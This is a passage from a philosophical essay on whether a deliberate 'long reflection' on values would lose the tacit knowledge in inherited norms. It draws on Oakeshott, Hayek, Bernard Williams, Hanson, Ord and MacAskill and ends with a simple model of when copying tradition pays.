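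The other Burkean reply is that piecemeal reform lets people correct such mistakes. Burke practiced this himself around 1780, when he drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and slavery as a step toward ending both. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the colonies in 1833, so piecemeal correction did eventually work, with the help of a large organized campaign. But the delay prolonged the suffering of enslaved people. Burke thought the evils of inconstancy "ten thousand times worse" than those of obstinacy and blind prejudice, but someone in the hold of a slave ship would probably have disagreed.

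Reformers can watch the effect of each step, as Burke advised, only if they hear from the people it affects. When people harmed by a custom can complain safely and others sometimes act on their complaints, the custom is repeatedly repaired, and there is good reason to think it contains the judgment of many people. There is much less reason to think this of a custom that no one has dared to criticize, even if it is far older.

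## Oakeshott on practical knowledge and the pursuit of moral ideals

Michael Oakeshott thought that part of what people know when they follow a custom exists only in how they follow it. In his view, an assembly that asked people why they keep an old custom and wrote down their answers would always miss some of the judgment the custom contains. This supports premise 2, that much of the knowledge behind norms is tacit or dispersed, more directly than Hayek's argument about markets does, because Hayek's shipper could have told someone which steamers would sail half empty.

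### The cookery book

Oakeshott (1947), in *Rationalism in Politics*, argues that every skilled activity requires two sorts of knowledge. People can put *technical knowledge* into rules, learn it from a book and apply it, whereas *practical knowledge* exists only in use and can't be put into rules. A cookery book contains the technique of cooking, but not everything a good cook knows. A recipe for custard may give the quantities and a time of ten minutes over low heat. An experienced cook takes the pan off after eight because the custard looks right, though she may be unable to describe what she saw. She learned to see it by working beside someone who made custard often.

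Practical knowledge sometimes becomes technical, as when cooks use a thermometer instead of relying on judgment. Oakeshott's argument allows the boundary between the two to move, provided that some part of every skill remains outside the rules. A cook using a thermometer, for example, still has to notice when it is touching the bottom of the pan.

Oakeshott argues that knowing what to do, and not just how to do it, takes practical knowledge as well as technique. A doctor, for example, needs practical knowledge to work out what is wrong with a patient as well as to have a good bedside manner. Oakeshott also holds that practical knowledge is about ends as well as means, so people's knowledge of what is worth valuing is partly practical. If he is right, an assembly could not avoid the problem by settling what people should value and leaving families to work out the details.

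Oakeshott calls the belief that only technical knowledge is really knowledge "rationalism." He traces it to Francis Bacon and René Descartes, who each wanted a method of inquiry with explicit rules. Bacon hoped his method would put all minds nearly on a level. Descartes came to doubt that a method could be enough, but his followers were less cautious. They liked techniques because they seem to start from no prior knowledge and end in certainty. Oakeshott thinks this is an illusion, since nobody learns rules without already knowing something. A person who knows one card game picks up another quickly, and the reader of a recipe must already know what simmering looks like.

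Oakeshott sees moral and political principles as abridgments of what people were already doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) cautions that experience and judgment are fallible too. Even people with long experience can repeat the same mistake for decades.

### Morality as habit and morality as ideals

In "The Tower of Babel" (1948), Oakeshott applied a similar distinction to morals, contrasting two forms of moral life, which Laursen (2013) describes in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*.

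Oakeshott describes one form of moral life as a habit of affection and conduct. People act in ordinary situations as they were brought up to act, without consulting a rule or thinking of what they do as serving an ideal. They learn this as they learn their native language, by living among people who already do it. A girl whose parents always invite a widowed neighbor to dinner learns to do the same, and also learns to be sorry when the neighbor doesn't come.

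Kevin Williams, in an essay on Oakeshott in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* (2014), distinguishes habit from mechanical drill. A soldier who stands to attention does exactly the same thing each time. Williams's example of a moral habit is Captain Brown in Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Cranford*, who is kind in many different ways without noticing it.

The other form is the conscious pursuit of ideals. People first decide in words which ideal to pursue, such as justice or equality. They defend this ideal against critics, work out what it requires in the case before them, and then act. Each step takes training. Laursen notes Oakeshott's complaint that in such a morality, having the right ideal matters more than acting on it.

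Real moralities mix habit with the pursuit of ideals. Oakeshott says that the pursuit of ideals could not be a whole morality by itself, in closing passages that a Japanese blog, *オークショット「バベルの塔」(5)【最終】西洋道徳の苦境* (2022), reproduces in English. But people brought up only in habits can't explain or defend what they do, and their habits may collapse in unfamiliar conditions or harden into superstition. Oakeshott therefore preferred a mixture in which habit guides most conduct and reflection criticizes it from time to time.

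Oakeshott thought the modern West had the opposite mixture, in which people expect reflection to produce their conduct and habit to serve as a check on it. He traced this to the later Greco-Roman world and to early Christianity, when believers turned a way of living into a creed. But he thought the older kind of morality had partly survived. People are not very disturbed when a preacher falls short of his ideals, since everyone does, but they are disturbed when he preaches social justice and lacks ordinary decency, although nobody has ever made ordinary decency into an ideal.

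Oakeshott also thought that conduct comes before ideals. He compared moral activity to writing a poem. A poet finds out what he means by writing, rather than starting with a complete meaning and translating it into words. In the same way, people find out what they value largely by living, and their ideals are later and partial descriptions of what they found. Hayek similarly remarked that people will know what they want when they see it. If both are right, Toby Ord's plan has its steps in the wrong order, since humanity would work out what is best in the second phase and carry it out in the third. Ord can reply that ordinary life continues during the second phase, so people would go on making such discoveries. This reply works only if those working out what is best treat how people live as evidence.

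### Why a society guided by ideals is unstable

Oakeshott used the Tower of Babel as an image of trying to reach perfection "as the crow flies". In the biblical story, people tried to build a tower that reached heaven, and God scattered them and confused their language. Oakeshott didn't object to individuals pursuing perfection this way, because someone who stakes everything on one ideal and fails can usually fall back on a society that has gone on as before. But a society that does the same may have destroyed the customs it would then need. *Rationalism in D&D (II)* (2013), a post on a games blog, quotes his advice that society "should always back the field", which in betting means putting money on all the other horses instead of the favorite.

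Oakeshott gives two reasons to expect the pursuit of moral ideals to fail. One is that every admirable ideal has an equally admirable opposite, such as liberty and order, or justice and charity. In a passage excerpted as *the moral ideal*, he writes that people eager for justice forget charity. Suppose a country is shocked by a light sentence and introduces fixed penalties in the name of justice. A few years later, a court has to imprison a mother for a small theft, and the public demands mercy. Sensible magistrates had already been balancing justice and mercy without a theory of how to do it.

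The other reason is that ideals are inflexible. People who have thought an ideal through are confident that it is right, so they see no reason to adjust it. This is consistent with Oakeshott's complaint that a society guided by ideals never thinks the same thing for long, if people who can't modify an ideal eventually replace it with another.

Custom, by contrast, changes constantly but never very suddenly. Oakeshott replies to people who call it blind, in a passage that *traditions encourage openness* (2019) reproduces, that it is only "blind as a bat", and bats get about very well in the dark. For example, when an aging mother begins to need help every day instead of every week, her children change what they do without announcing a new principle, and after enough such cases the neighbors expect something different of children.

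That describes many customs fairly, but not foot-binding, which lasted for centuries and then collapsed within a few decades. Oakeshott says revolutionary change is typical of things with few internal resources for change, and foot-binding was evidently one of them, since no family could safely drop it alone. His account therefore works best for customs that one household can adjust alone. Even for these customs he offers little evidence, and Kevin Williams complains that his writing on moral habit has few illustrations.

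### How a tradition changes from within

Oakeshott gave a fuller account of change in "Political Education", his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, where he described politics as "the pursuit of intimations". An intimation is a hint in a society's existing arrangements of something they do not yet fully provide. His example, which Fuller (2023) discusses in *Oakeshott's Pilgrimage Past J. S. Mill*, was votes for women. British law and custom had come to treat women as citizens in most other respects, so their exclusion from voting had become an absurdity. Giving them the vote removed that absurdity, but Oakeshott did not call the change progress.

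Four years earlier, in *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott had put "Votes for Women" on a list of rationalist projects, next to the revival of Gaelic and H. G. Wells's world state. He could have reconciled the two judgments by saying that campaigners argued from abstract rights while the reform succeeded because of how women already lived. Still, if Oakeshott himself could put the same reform on either side of his distinction, other people will have trouble using it to decide which reforms to support.

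Oakeshott did not mainly intend the phrase for that purpose. As Fuller explains, it describes what politicians succeed in doing, whatever they believe they are doing. On this view, nobody can act on an abstract principle alone. The French and Russian revolutionaries fell back on practices and ideas they claimed to have left behind, though their misunderstanding of what they could do caused much turmoil. But if everyone pursues intimations, the members of a long reflection would too. An Oakeshottian could still warn them that they will do it badly if they think they are doing something else.

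People also disagree about what a tradition intimates. An opponent of votes for women in 1910 could have agreed that the law was inconsistent but proposed to fix this by taking away some of women's other rights instead of giving them the vote. Coherence alone doesn't favor either remedy, just as it did not help slaves when American judges made the law of slavery more consistent. Anyone who thinks the vote was obviously the right remedy is relying on something besides coherence, such as what women themselves wanted.

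Laursen reports a related objection by the political theorist Neal Wood, who asked how a tradition can be a standard if it is always changing, and how anyone can tell what belongs to it. The comparison with language partly answers this. English changes all the time, yet its speakers can usually tell a new expression from a mistake. People agree less often about whether a new moral practice is a mistake, particularly when some of them benefit from the old one.

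Oakeshott's argument does not depend on selection. He wrote that John Stuart Mill had given up relying on general principles in politics but replaced them with a theory of human progress. Oakeshott wanted to go further and do without any general theory of the direction of social change. Hayek's account of how successful groups spread their norms is such a theory, and Oakeshott thought even Hayek's plan to resist all planning belonged to the rationalist style of politics.

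For Oakeshott, a tradition contains knowledge because people practice it skillfully now, not because it outlasted its rivals. His defense doesn't need premise 1 in Hayek's form, so it survives the free-rider objection and the shortage of evidence about how particular norms spread. But he also gives up the reason that selection was supposed to provide for thinking that a long-lived norm does people some good. Skillful practice doesn't supply that reason, because people can also be skilled at harmful practices, as the women who bound girls' feet often were.

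### Writing down the norm of truthfulness

Truthfulness is a useful test of Oakeshott's view, because most people think they could write the rule down. A first version might be that nobody should say something they believe to be false in order to make another person believe it. It needs exceptions for at least the following cases:

- bluffing in poker and other games in which the players have agreed to it;
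- arranging a surprise party;
- giving a polite answer to "How are you?";
- misleading someone who would use the truth to do serious harm;
- comforting someone to whom the truth would bring only pain, unless they need it to make a decision.

Kevin Williams gives an example that would fall under the fourth exception. A man hides the car keys of someone who often drives drunk, then lies about where they are. The man can justify the lie by saying that respect for life matters more.

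Suppose an old man dying in hospital asks his daughter whether he will be home in time to plant the beans. The list does not settle what she should say. He may want a forecast, or he may be asking her not to talk about dying yet, or trying to find out whether *she* can bear to. If he has not signed his will, he may need the truth today. She can probably tell what he means from his voice, and from the way he has asked questions for forty years. She might say "I'd like that", which is true, and wait to see whether he asks again. Someone with only the list might think she had to choose between a painful truth and a lie.

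Adding more exceptions would not help much, because applying words such as "serious" and "need" also takes judgment, as would applying any definitions of them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* makes this point about a much simpler rule, "no vehicles in the park", which nobody can apply without deciding what counts as a vehicle.

The list also leaves out that a truthful person rarely looks for an exception. The daughter doesn't begin by asking whether she may lie this time. Someone who checks the list whenever the truth is awkward will often find an excuse, and could become less truthful even if every item on the list is correct.

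So far the example supports Oakeshott, but experienced people can also share an exception they ought not to make. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90 percent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Many of these doctors must have been good at reading patients, and they used that skill to conceal the diagnosis. They could not easily learn from experience that this was a mistake, because a doctor who never tells patients the truth does not find out how they would have taken it. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues surveyed doctors at a hospital in Rochester, New York, and found that 97 percent preferred to tell patients.

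The change came partly from better treatments, which had made the diagnosis less hopeless. But patients, lawyers and philosophers had also been arguing that people have a right to know, a general principle of the kind Oakeshott distrusted. The principle showed what was wrong with the habit, but doctors could not learn from it how to break the news, which young doctors still learn largely by watching older ones. This is close to the mixture Oakeshott preferred, in which people act from habit and use reflection to criticize it, although in this case the criticism overturned a habit that nearly all the practitioners shared.

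### Whether reflection destroys ethical knowledge

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge people already have, which is a stronger claim than that written rules leave things out.

Williams's argument concerns thick concepts, such as *cruel*, *treacherous* and *brave*, which describe an action and also suggest a reason for or against it. He imagines a society whose members rarely reflect on their practices in general terms. They apply their thick concepts carefully, mostly agree about cases, and withdraw a judgment when they find they had the facts wrong. Williams thinks that such people have ethical knowledge. Then they begin to ask whether they should use these concepts at all. If they abandon a concept, they can no longer know the things it allowed them to say. Even if they reflected well, they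 may end up knowing less, because they are left with more general words, such as *right* and *ought*, and have no settled way of agreeing on how to apply them.

One reply is that some of what reflection destroys was never knowledge. Sixteenth-century townspeople could often agree about who was a heretic. When their descendants stopped thinking of people as heretics, they could still say which doctrines a person denied. They lost only the false belief that such a person deserved to be burned.

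Other cases are mixed. Suppose villagers call a grown daughter *undutiful* if she neglects her parents. The word helps them notice a pattern of small failures, such as short visits and unanswered letters, that no single principle would pick out. But they also apply it to a daughter who takes a job in the city, and not to her brother who does the same. If the villagers grow embarrassed by the word and drop it, they get rid of a double standard, but they may also become worse at noticing when an old person is lonely.

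Williams could answer that the villagers' judgment about the daughter was true as they meant it. If they meant only that she had broken the local rule for daughters, he is right. But then she can agree with them and ask why the rule should count against her. If they meant that she really had a duty her brother lacked, they needed a reason they did not have. Either way, they did not know the part of the judgment that was supposed to guide her conduct.

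Williams did not recommend that people avoid reflection. He thought that a society could not deliberately return to an unreflective state, and that ethical knowledge is not the only thing worth having in ethical life. His argument that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge gives some support to the second half of premise 3, that convened reflection loses what norms contain. But reflection can also produce thick concepts. In 1975 women in Ithaca, New York, met to compare their experiences at work and began to use the term "sexual harassment". Many of them had known for years that something was wrong but had found it hard to explain. The meetings put some of their tacit knowledge into words, and other people could then recognize sexual harassment elsewhere.

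### Communities with cruel habits

Comparing morality to a language explains a good deal about how people learn morals and how morals change. Its main weakness is that it makes it hard to see how a whole community could be wrong. A new use of a word becomes correct when every English speaker adopts it, but binding girls' feet still causes them pain when every family in a district does it.

Critics have accused Oakeshott of relativism. Fennell, who defends him, reviews the charge. For Oakeshott, a belief is true if it coheres with the rest of experience, and there is nothing outside experience to compare it with. Mark Mitchell once objected that this gives no way to choose between two stable moral traditions, and quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that coherence can stabilize a false view as easily as a true one. Mitchell later decided that his objection missed Oakeshott's point,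 because it asks for a standard outside every tradition, an idea Oakeshott thought made no sense. But Mitchell still thought that one tradition might contain conflicting intimations of equal authority.

Fennell denies that relativism follows in either case. He stresses that, for Oakeshott, knowledge is whatever experience obliges people to accept, so they can't simply choose the view they like. This answers the charge that anything goes, but it is less helpful when a mother feels obliged to bind her daughter's feet and a missionary feels obliged to stop her.

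Oakeshott's best answer to this problem is that a community with a cruel custom usually has other habits that conflict with it. Parents who bound their daughters' feet also comforted them when they cried. A reformer could appeal to that affection, and people who had never heard of an abstract right would understand. But footbinding continued for centuries despite that affection. To end the practice, reformers had to say explicitly that it was wrong and organize families to give it up together.

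They also needed reasons they could give to people who did not already agree. The philosopher R. S. Peters objected that Oakeshott made moral principles look like spurious justifications. Kevin Williams thinks there is some basis for this objection in the early essays, but not in *On Human Conduct* (1975), where Oakeshott accepts that people must be able to justify their moral choices and describes several ways of doing so. This later view is more plausible, and it gives reflection a larger role. A kind person in a decent community may seldom need to state a principle, but someone who wants to end footbinding has to explain to a girl's parents, and to the parents of the boys she might marry, why the custom should stop.

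## Whether a convened reflection must be hubristic

The societies against foot-binding wanted to change one custom in one country, whereas a long reflection would consider every value that people hold and could outlast any existing institution. Critics find this arrogant because it might require more power than anyone should have, or knowledge that no one could acquire. These objections are easy to confuse, but Premise 3, that undesigned change uses the information in old norms and convened reflection loses it, depends only on the one about knowledge.

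### Hanson on the power it would take

Robin Hanson's 2021 attack on the idea is mainly about power. He argues, against Ord's plan to delay irreversible steps, that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that tend in the same direction, and within a few decades the result is something a society could undo only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided in 1910 that cars would leave millions of Americans living too far from a shop to walk there, but to reverse this now the country would have to rebuild its suburbs. To prevent all such changes for centuries, somebody would have to control everyday decisions about what to build, invent and buy. That would be far more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

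Hanson also expects the wait to change the people waiting. Generations who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think such a world ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could prolong it, perhaps forever.

How likely this is depends on the voting rule. Suppose 200 governments must all agree before the reflection can end, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being ready in any century. The chance that all of them are ready is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so they would take seven or eight centuries on average to agree. If each government has a 95 percent chance of being ready, the average is nearly three million years. A rule that lets any government go ahead alone has the opposite problem. If each has a 1 percent chance per century of starting something irreversible, the chance that at least one does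 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Governments influence one another, so the real figures would be less extreme. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but 101 governments could then commit the other 99 to something permanent.

Ord thinks Hanson is attacking a straw man. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he writes that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy, and people could take some of these steps once they understood the risks. Under this proposal, the suburbs could keep growing and nobody would have to live in a static world.

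This answers much of Hanson's objection, but some radical steps are harder to block than others. A fleet of starships would be expensive and hard to hide, so a few rich countries might be able to stop it by agreement. But one of Ord's examples of a bold step in *The Precipice* is genetically improving human biology, which couples could choose one child at a time in thousands of clinics. Governments would need something like the intrusive control Hanson describes to stop them all.

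The starting point may also be hard to reach. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity could remove the great risks without first making momentous decisions, an objection the EA Forum's entry also summarizes. A world body strong enough to prevent every irreversible step might itself be impossible to get rid of.

### If everyone cooperated

Hanson's objection would lose its force if coordination were easy, so that everyone agreed to wait, nobody cheated, and everyone was willing to stop when the work was done. Hayek's objection would remain, because even these cooperative people could not write down how a son helps his proud father wash. Their conclusions about the care of parents would therefore leave that out.

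Stocker also doubts that people would solve moral philosophy away from the situations that raise moral questions. Medicine offers some support for this. Until doctors had ventilators, no family had to decide when to switch one off, and people learned much of what they now believe about such decisions by facing them. A society that stopped inventing things in 1850 to settle the ethics of dying would have missed some of the hardest cases.

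*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that practical work also helps moral thinking indirectly, because engineering gives logical thinking prestige and makes the necessary training widely available. It adds that a long reflection would weaken selection among ideas. Ideas that help people survive and have children tend to spread, but they would have less of an advantage in a world with little war, a capped population and no new settlements. Weaker selection may not be a serious loss, because an idea can spread this way without being right.

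Some questions, though, seem to need argument more than experience. *For A Deep Reflection* compares two theories about the value of a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a trillion people each have a welfare of 0.5, so their lives are barely good. Under totalism, this world's value is plus 500 billion, and under the critical-level theory it is minus 500 billion. People who lived there would know what such a life is like, which might help them decide where to put the threshold, but it is hard to see how any experience could show them whether to use a threshold at all.

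A reader of that essay objects that long arguments are unreliable because any step might be mistaken. If an argument has fifty steps and each is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all fifty are right is about 8 percent. The reader therefore wants people to expand into space while they reflect, so that they can test their ideas against the world. This is good advice when people can undo their mistakes, but if they filled a galaxy with the wrong kind of minds, they might discover the mistake too late to correct it.

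### What the defenders ask for

Recent defenders of a convened reflection propose something more modest than ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. In his January 2026 Forethought essay, MacAskill describes viatopia as a waystation, and says that people can often recognize a good waystation without knowing their destination. He rejects utopianism because every generation has been confident about the perfect society and later generations have found its ideas obviously wrong. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, isn't enough. Superintelligent AI may bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some idea of where they are heading to rank them.

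MacAskill suggests looking for things that would help a society whatever it turned out to want, such as scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. He compares this to lost travelers climbing to higher ground to look around. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek similarly compares rules of conduct to a pocket knife that a man takes on a walking tour without knowing what he will use it for. In his view, large societies are possible because their members have to agree only on such all-purpose means, not on ends.

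MacAskill and Hayek both advise people who don't know where they are going, but they disagree about how those people get what they need. Hayek thought people mostly inherit it and can't give adequate reasons for it, while MacAskill thinks they can at least begin to list it. MacAskill also wants the institutions of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, and a follower of Hayek would ask what happens if those institutions turn out to be a mistake.

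*For A Deep Reflection* defends something more modest. Its author concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and asks only that people think carefully before making decisions that will matter for billions of years, an idea the author calls "even a bit trivial". Few people would disagree with it, partly because it leaves open who should do the thinking and who may stop someone from acting without it.

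Dai doubts that more thinking would be enough, because the people doing it are too flawed. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realize how bad they are. They also care a lot about status but seldom discuss it, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. Dai therefore wants a long process of correction before anyone builds extremely powerful technology, and admits that it may fail. Dai's main reason for hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. Dai wants to preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

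Dai's position is surprisingly close to Hayek's, because he relies on a process that nobody designed or fully understands and wants to protect it from people who are too sure of their plans. One reader replied that the moral progress is not mysterious, because machines made it easier to live without slaves and publicity rewards people for seeming kind. That explanation is too simple, since Parliament paid slave owners 20 million pounds when it abolished slavery in most of the British colonies, but the reader is right that progress may not continue if people just wait for it.

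Ord replied to Dai that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has improved morals over thousands of years. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure because people might then get stuck. So in Ord's version, people would have to organize the delay of radical steps, but most of the moral thinking would hardly count as convened reflection.

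Ord and Dai still disagree about the order of the steps. Ord would make humanity safe first, while Dai doubts that anyone can secure the process until most of the correction is done. If Dai is right, the officials who decide which steps to delay will have the same flaws as everyone else.

### Writing values, testing them and blocking irreversible steps

These proposals combine three tasks that require different kinds of knowledge. An assembly could write down what people should value, help people test different values by living by them, or block irreversible steps.

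The argument from dispersed and tacit knowledge is strongest against writing values down, especially if the values depend on particular circumstances, as family duties do, and people have to obey them. It is weaker against general principles and procedures. Hayek observes that mothers who could never agree on whose desperately ill child a doctor should see first will readily agree, before anyone is ill, that he should see the children in some regular order. They can agree because none of them knows who will benefit. People who made rules today for settling distant galaxies would be in a similar position, since they could not know which of their descendants would gain.

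When people test values by living according to them, they use everything they know, including what they can't put into words. Hayek recommended this. In a line from *The Constitution of Liberty* quoted in Cato Unbound, he says that groups with partly different rules make it possible to select the more effective ones. MacAskill also likes the idea, and according to a review in Prospect, he favors a society of moral exploration in which different opinions compete. He has also suggested charter cities, which would try out different policies and forms of government, though Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls such projects "extremely quixotic" and almost certainly counterproductive.

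In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and then letting them trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but worried that many people would miss the right answer if there is one.

The length of a long reflection would help in testing norms, because selection among them takes many generations and a thousand years contains about forty. An organizer could also compare otherwise similar communities, so that people would be less likely to copy the wrong habit from a successful neighbor. The organizer would need enough power to keep the peace and protect anyone who wanted to leave, but would not have to know how people ought to live. Children born into a failed experiment would not have chosen it, though the same is true of children born into a bad custom.

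Hayek even provides some support for blocking irreversible steps. He says that evolved rules may often prevent frequent, minor disturbances of society, "but not rare causes of its total disruption". A village that loses a barn every few years can develop a custom of helping to rebuild it, but no custom can develop in response to a disaster that leaves no survivors.

Hayek also thought that any new international authority should, for a long time, have power only to restrain governments from harming other countries, not to order them to do particular things. Ord makes a similar guess in *The Precipice*, favoring the minimum of binding constraints needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone.

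An authority that says "not yet" can do so without knowing which future is best, but it has to know which steps would damage people's ability to choose later, and this can be a question about values. In 2018 MacAskill said that a better ability to empathize seemed extremely good, whatever moral view turned out to be right. Suppose a clinic offers a genetic change that makes children more empathetic, and the children grow up to disagree with their parents about punishment and are unwilling to change back. The authority would have to decide whether they see moral questions more clearly or have a new bias, which is the kind of question the reflection was supposed to answer. The knowledge argument therefore applies to some attempts to block such steps, but much less to a simple ban on settling other galaxies.

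### Hayek's plan to resist planning

People who want to leave value change undesigned have a plan too, which is why Oakeshott thought Hayek shared the rationalists' style of politics. Oakeshott was criticizing *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek's attack on central planning. In a passage reproduced by FEE, an American free-market foundation, Oakeshott says the book matters less for the strength of its doctrine than for being a doctrine, though he grants that a plan to resist all planning "may be better than its opposite". An essay in VoegelinView accepts the charge and quotes Cheung (2014), who says Hayek relies on a doctrine derived from abstract political principles.

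The same complaint applies to premise 3 if it becomes advice for all of humanity. Someone who recommends undesigned change for the next thousand years is judging how the whole process will turn out, and Hayekians usually say that nobody can judge this. However, a plan may be good even if it belongs to a style of politics that Oakeshott disliked.

Hayek also had a reply, in an early essay that Bruce Caldwell quotes in *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He distinguished planning a system of general rules, within which people decide for themselves what to do, from planning what each person does. Only the second requires a central body to know everyone's circumstances. Ord could argue that a rule against settling other galaxies too soon is planning of the first kind, since it would leave everyone on Earth free to live in their own way.

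Hayek was willing to plan general rules in detail. The third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* contains a model constitution with two elected assemblies. One runs the government, much as parliaments do now. The other makes the laws that private citizens must obey, and may pass only general rules that apply to an unknown number of future cases. Each year, the people who turn 45 elect some of their own number to this second assembly for fifteen years. Members can't stand again, but they are guaranteed a respectable public post afterward, such as lay judge, so they don't need to please a party. Hayek even proposes clubs where people of the same age could meet from about 18 and get to know possible candidates.

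Hayek would be pleased if the lawmakers had time to spare, because they could "reflect on the principles of government". He therefore designed a small-scale convened reflection of his own.

Jerram (2026) stresses that Hayek consistently worried about special interests capturing a constitution. MacAskill likewise called capture a potentially devastating problem for a body he described to Patel, in which randomly chosen citizens would look after the interests of future generations. A panel would judge their work thirty years later, and their pensions might depend on the result. MacAskill doubted that the scheme would work but would love some country to try it, which is hardly more hubristic than Hayek's assembly.

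Caldwell calls Hayek's model constitution as bald an example of constructivism as ever existed, but suggests two ways to defend him. The first is that it may have been only a thought experiment. Hayek does say that he isn't proposing it for present use, and that no country with a firm constitutional tradition should adopt it. The second is that anyone might be free to propose a new rule, as long as evolution selects among the rules people try. Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, also argues that Hayek's support for spontaneous growth is compatible with his support for design.

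Caldwell's distinction between proposing and selecting also applies to the long reflection, which need not be hubristic if people can reject its proposals. This defense fails for a step that humanity could take only once, because there would be no alternatives left to select from.

One of Hayek's reasons for drafting the constitution is harder to reconcile with premise 2, that much of the knowledge behind norms is tacit or dispersed. He says countries without a constitutional tradition will have to write down much of the unwritten belief that has restrained governments elsewhere. If people can do that, a good deal of what a tradition contains is not tacit. If they can't, his constitution probably won't work in the countries that need it most.

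Other Hayekians doubt that constitutional design can work anywhere. *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design* (Calabresi 2016) replies to four scholars who argue that lawmakers can't design a constitution to produce the ends they want, because every design sets off a spontaneous order that its framers could never have imagined. Whether or not they are right about ordinary constitutions, a reflection that lasted 10,000 years would very likely set off such an order. That makes Hanson's permanent stasis seem less likely, but it also means nobody could promise that the reflection would stay open-minded.

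### Immanent criticism and a modest assembly

Hayek thought people could criticize their morals by judging one inherited rule against others, which he called immanent criticism. He said the test was mainly whether the rules let people's actions fit together, and only secondarily whether the rules were logically consistent.

His example is a society in which landowners customarily let water run off their land and damage their neighbors' fields. People tolerate this, though it keeps upsetting somebody's plans. Then one farmer, out of consideration for the neighbor below, starts holding back the water. This breaks with the custom, but his new rule fits better with the other rules, which let people make plans and rely on them. Others may copy him until it becomes the general custom.

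Now suppose that five farms share a slope, and a ditch on one would only send the water to the next, so they need a shared drain. The farmers meet, agree that nobody should flood anybody else, and divide the work. They reason as the single farmer did, and meet only because none of them can solve the problem alone. The families who pledged to give up foot-binding were in the same position. Immanent criticism is therefore compatible with a modest convened reflection, and sometimes requires one.

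A long reflection would question far more than drainage. But Hayek's objection to redesigning a whole morality applies only if people try to do it all at once, and people who questioned one rule at a time for 10,000 years might eventually replace every rule they started with.

Ord wants a long reflection to find the true answers to moral questions, if there are any, while Hayek thought that no system of morals could be independent of the society in which people live. Hayek imagines an old Inuit man whose group has left him behind to die at the start of the winter migration, in keeping with their morals and with his approval. Hayek thinks it would be wrong to revive the man unless the rescuer could bring him into a different society and provide for his survival there. Many people would disagree, but participants in a long reflection could consider both views. As *For A Deep Reflection* points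 out, careful thought can improve decisions even if morality isn't objective.

A more important difference is whether people have to accept the result. A sixth farmer, higher up the slope, may think the others have put their drain in the wrong place. If they let him dig his own, everyone can compare the two after the next heavy rain. But damming the river would flood the valley permanently and leave no second try, so they should hear him out before they start.

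## What traditions are worth when the environment changes

Premise 4 is that old norms carry information about conditions that still hold. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, distinguishes two ways copying loses knowledge. Copying can degrade knowledge that is still true, as when Europeans took maize home without the lime treatment, or it can faithfully preserve something that no longer is, as when the descendants of herders answer insults with violence in places that have police. Premise 4 would fail in the second way.

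Most norms become outdated to some degree, but people may still do better to follow them than to work things out afresh, depending on how much has changed. MacAskill thinks an economy that doubles every twenty years is already changing too much for tradition to be the better guide, though whether he is right depends on more than the speed of change.

### Copying or finding out

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of when it pays to copy other people. The economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use a simplified version. In each generation, people choose between two actions, such as training a son in the family trade or sending him to school. One action suits current conditions and is worth β to whoever takes it, while the other loses them β. Between one generation and the next there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which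 either action is equally likely to be the right one. (Half of all shocks therefore change nothing.)

Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation and lose nothing by doing so. Everyone else gives up κ, which is less than β, to find out which action is right, and so ends up with β − κ.

How well a traditionalist does depends on how long ago somebody last checked. Let *x* be the share of traditionalists. With probability 1 − *x*, the person they copy had found out the answer, which is still right if there has been no shock since. With probability *x*(1 − *x*), they copy someone who had copied someone who found out, and the answer has had to last two generations, and so on. Once a shock has come, the copied action is as likely to be wrong as right, so it is worth nothing on average. A traditionalist can therefore expect

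β[(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ) + *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ)² + …] = β(1 − *x*)(1 − Δ) / (1 − *x*(1 − Δ)).

In the model, people who do better have more children, who take after their parents, so the shares shift until both types do equally well. Setting the expression above equal to β − κ and solving for *x* gives the share of traditionalists at which this happens:

*x*\* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

This holds while Δ is below κ/β. Once Δ reaches κ/β, nobody copies. The table gives the share of traditionalists when β is 1.

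| Chance of a shock in each generation (Δ) | Finding out costs 0.5 | Finding out costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

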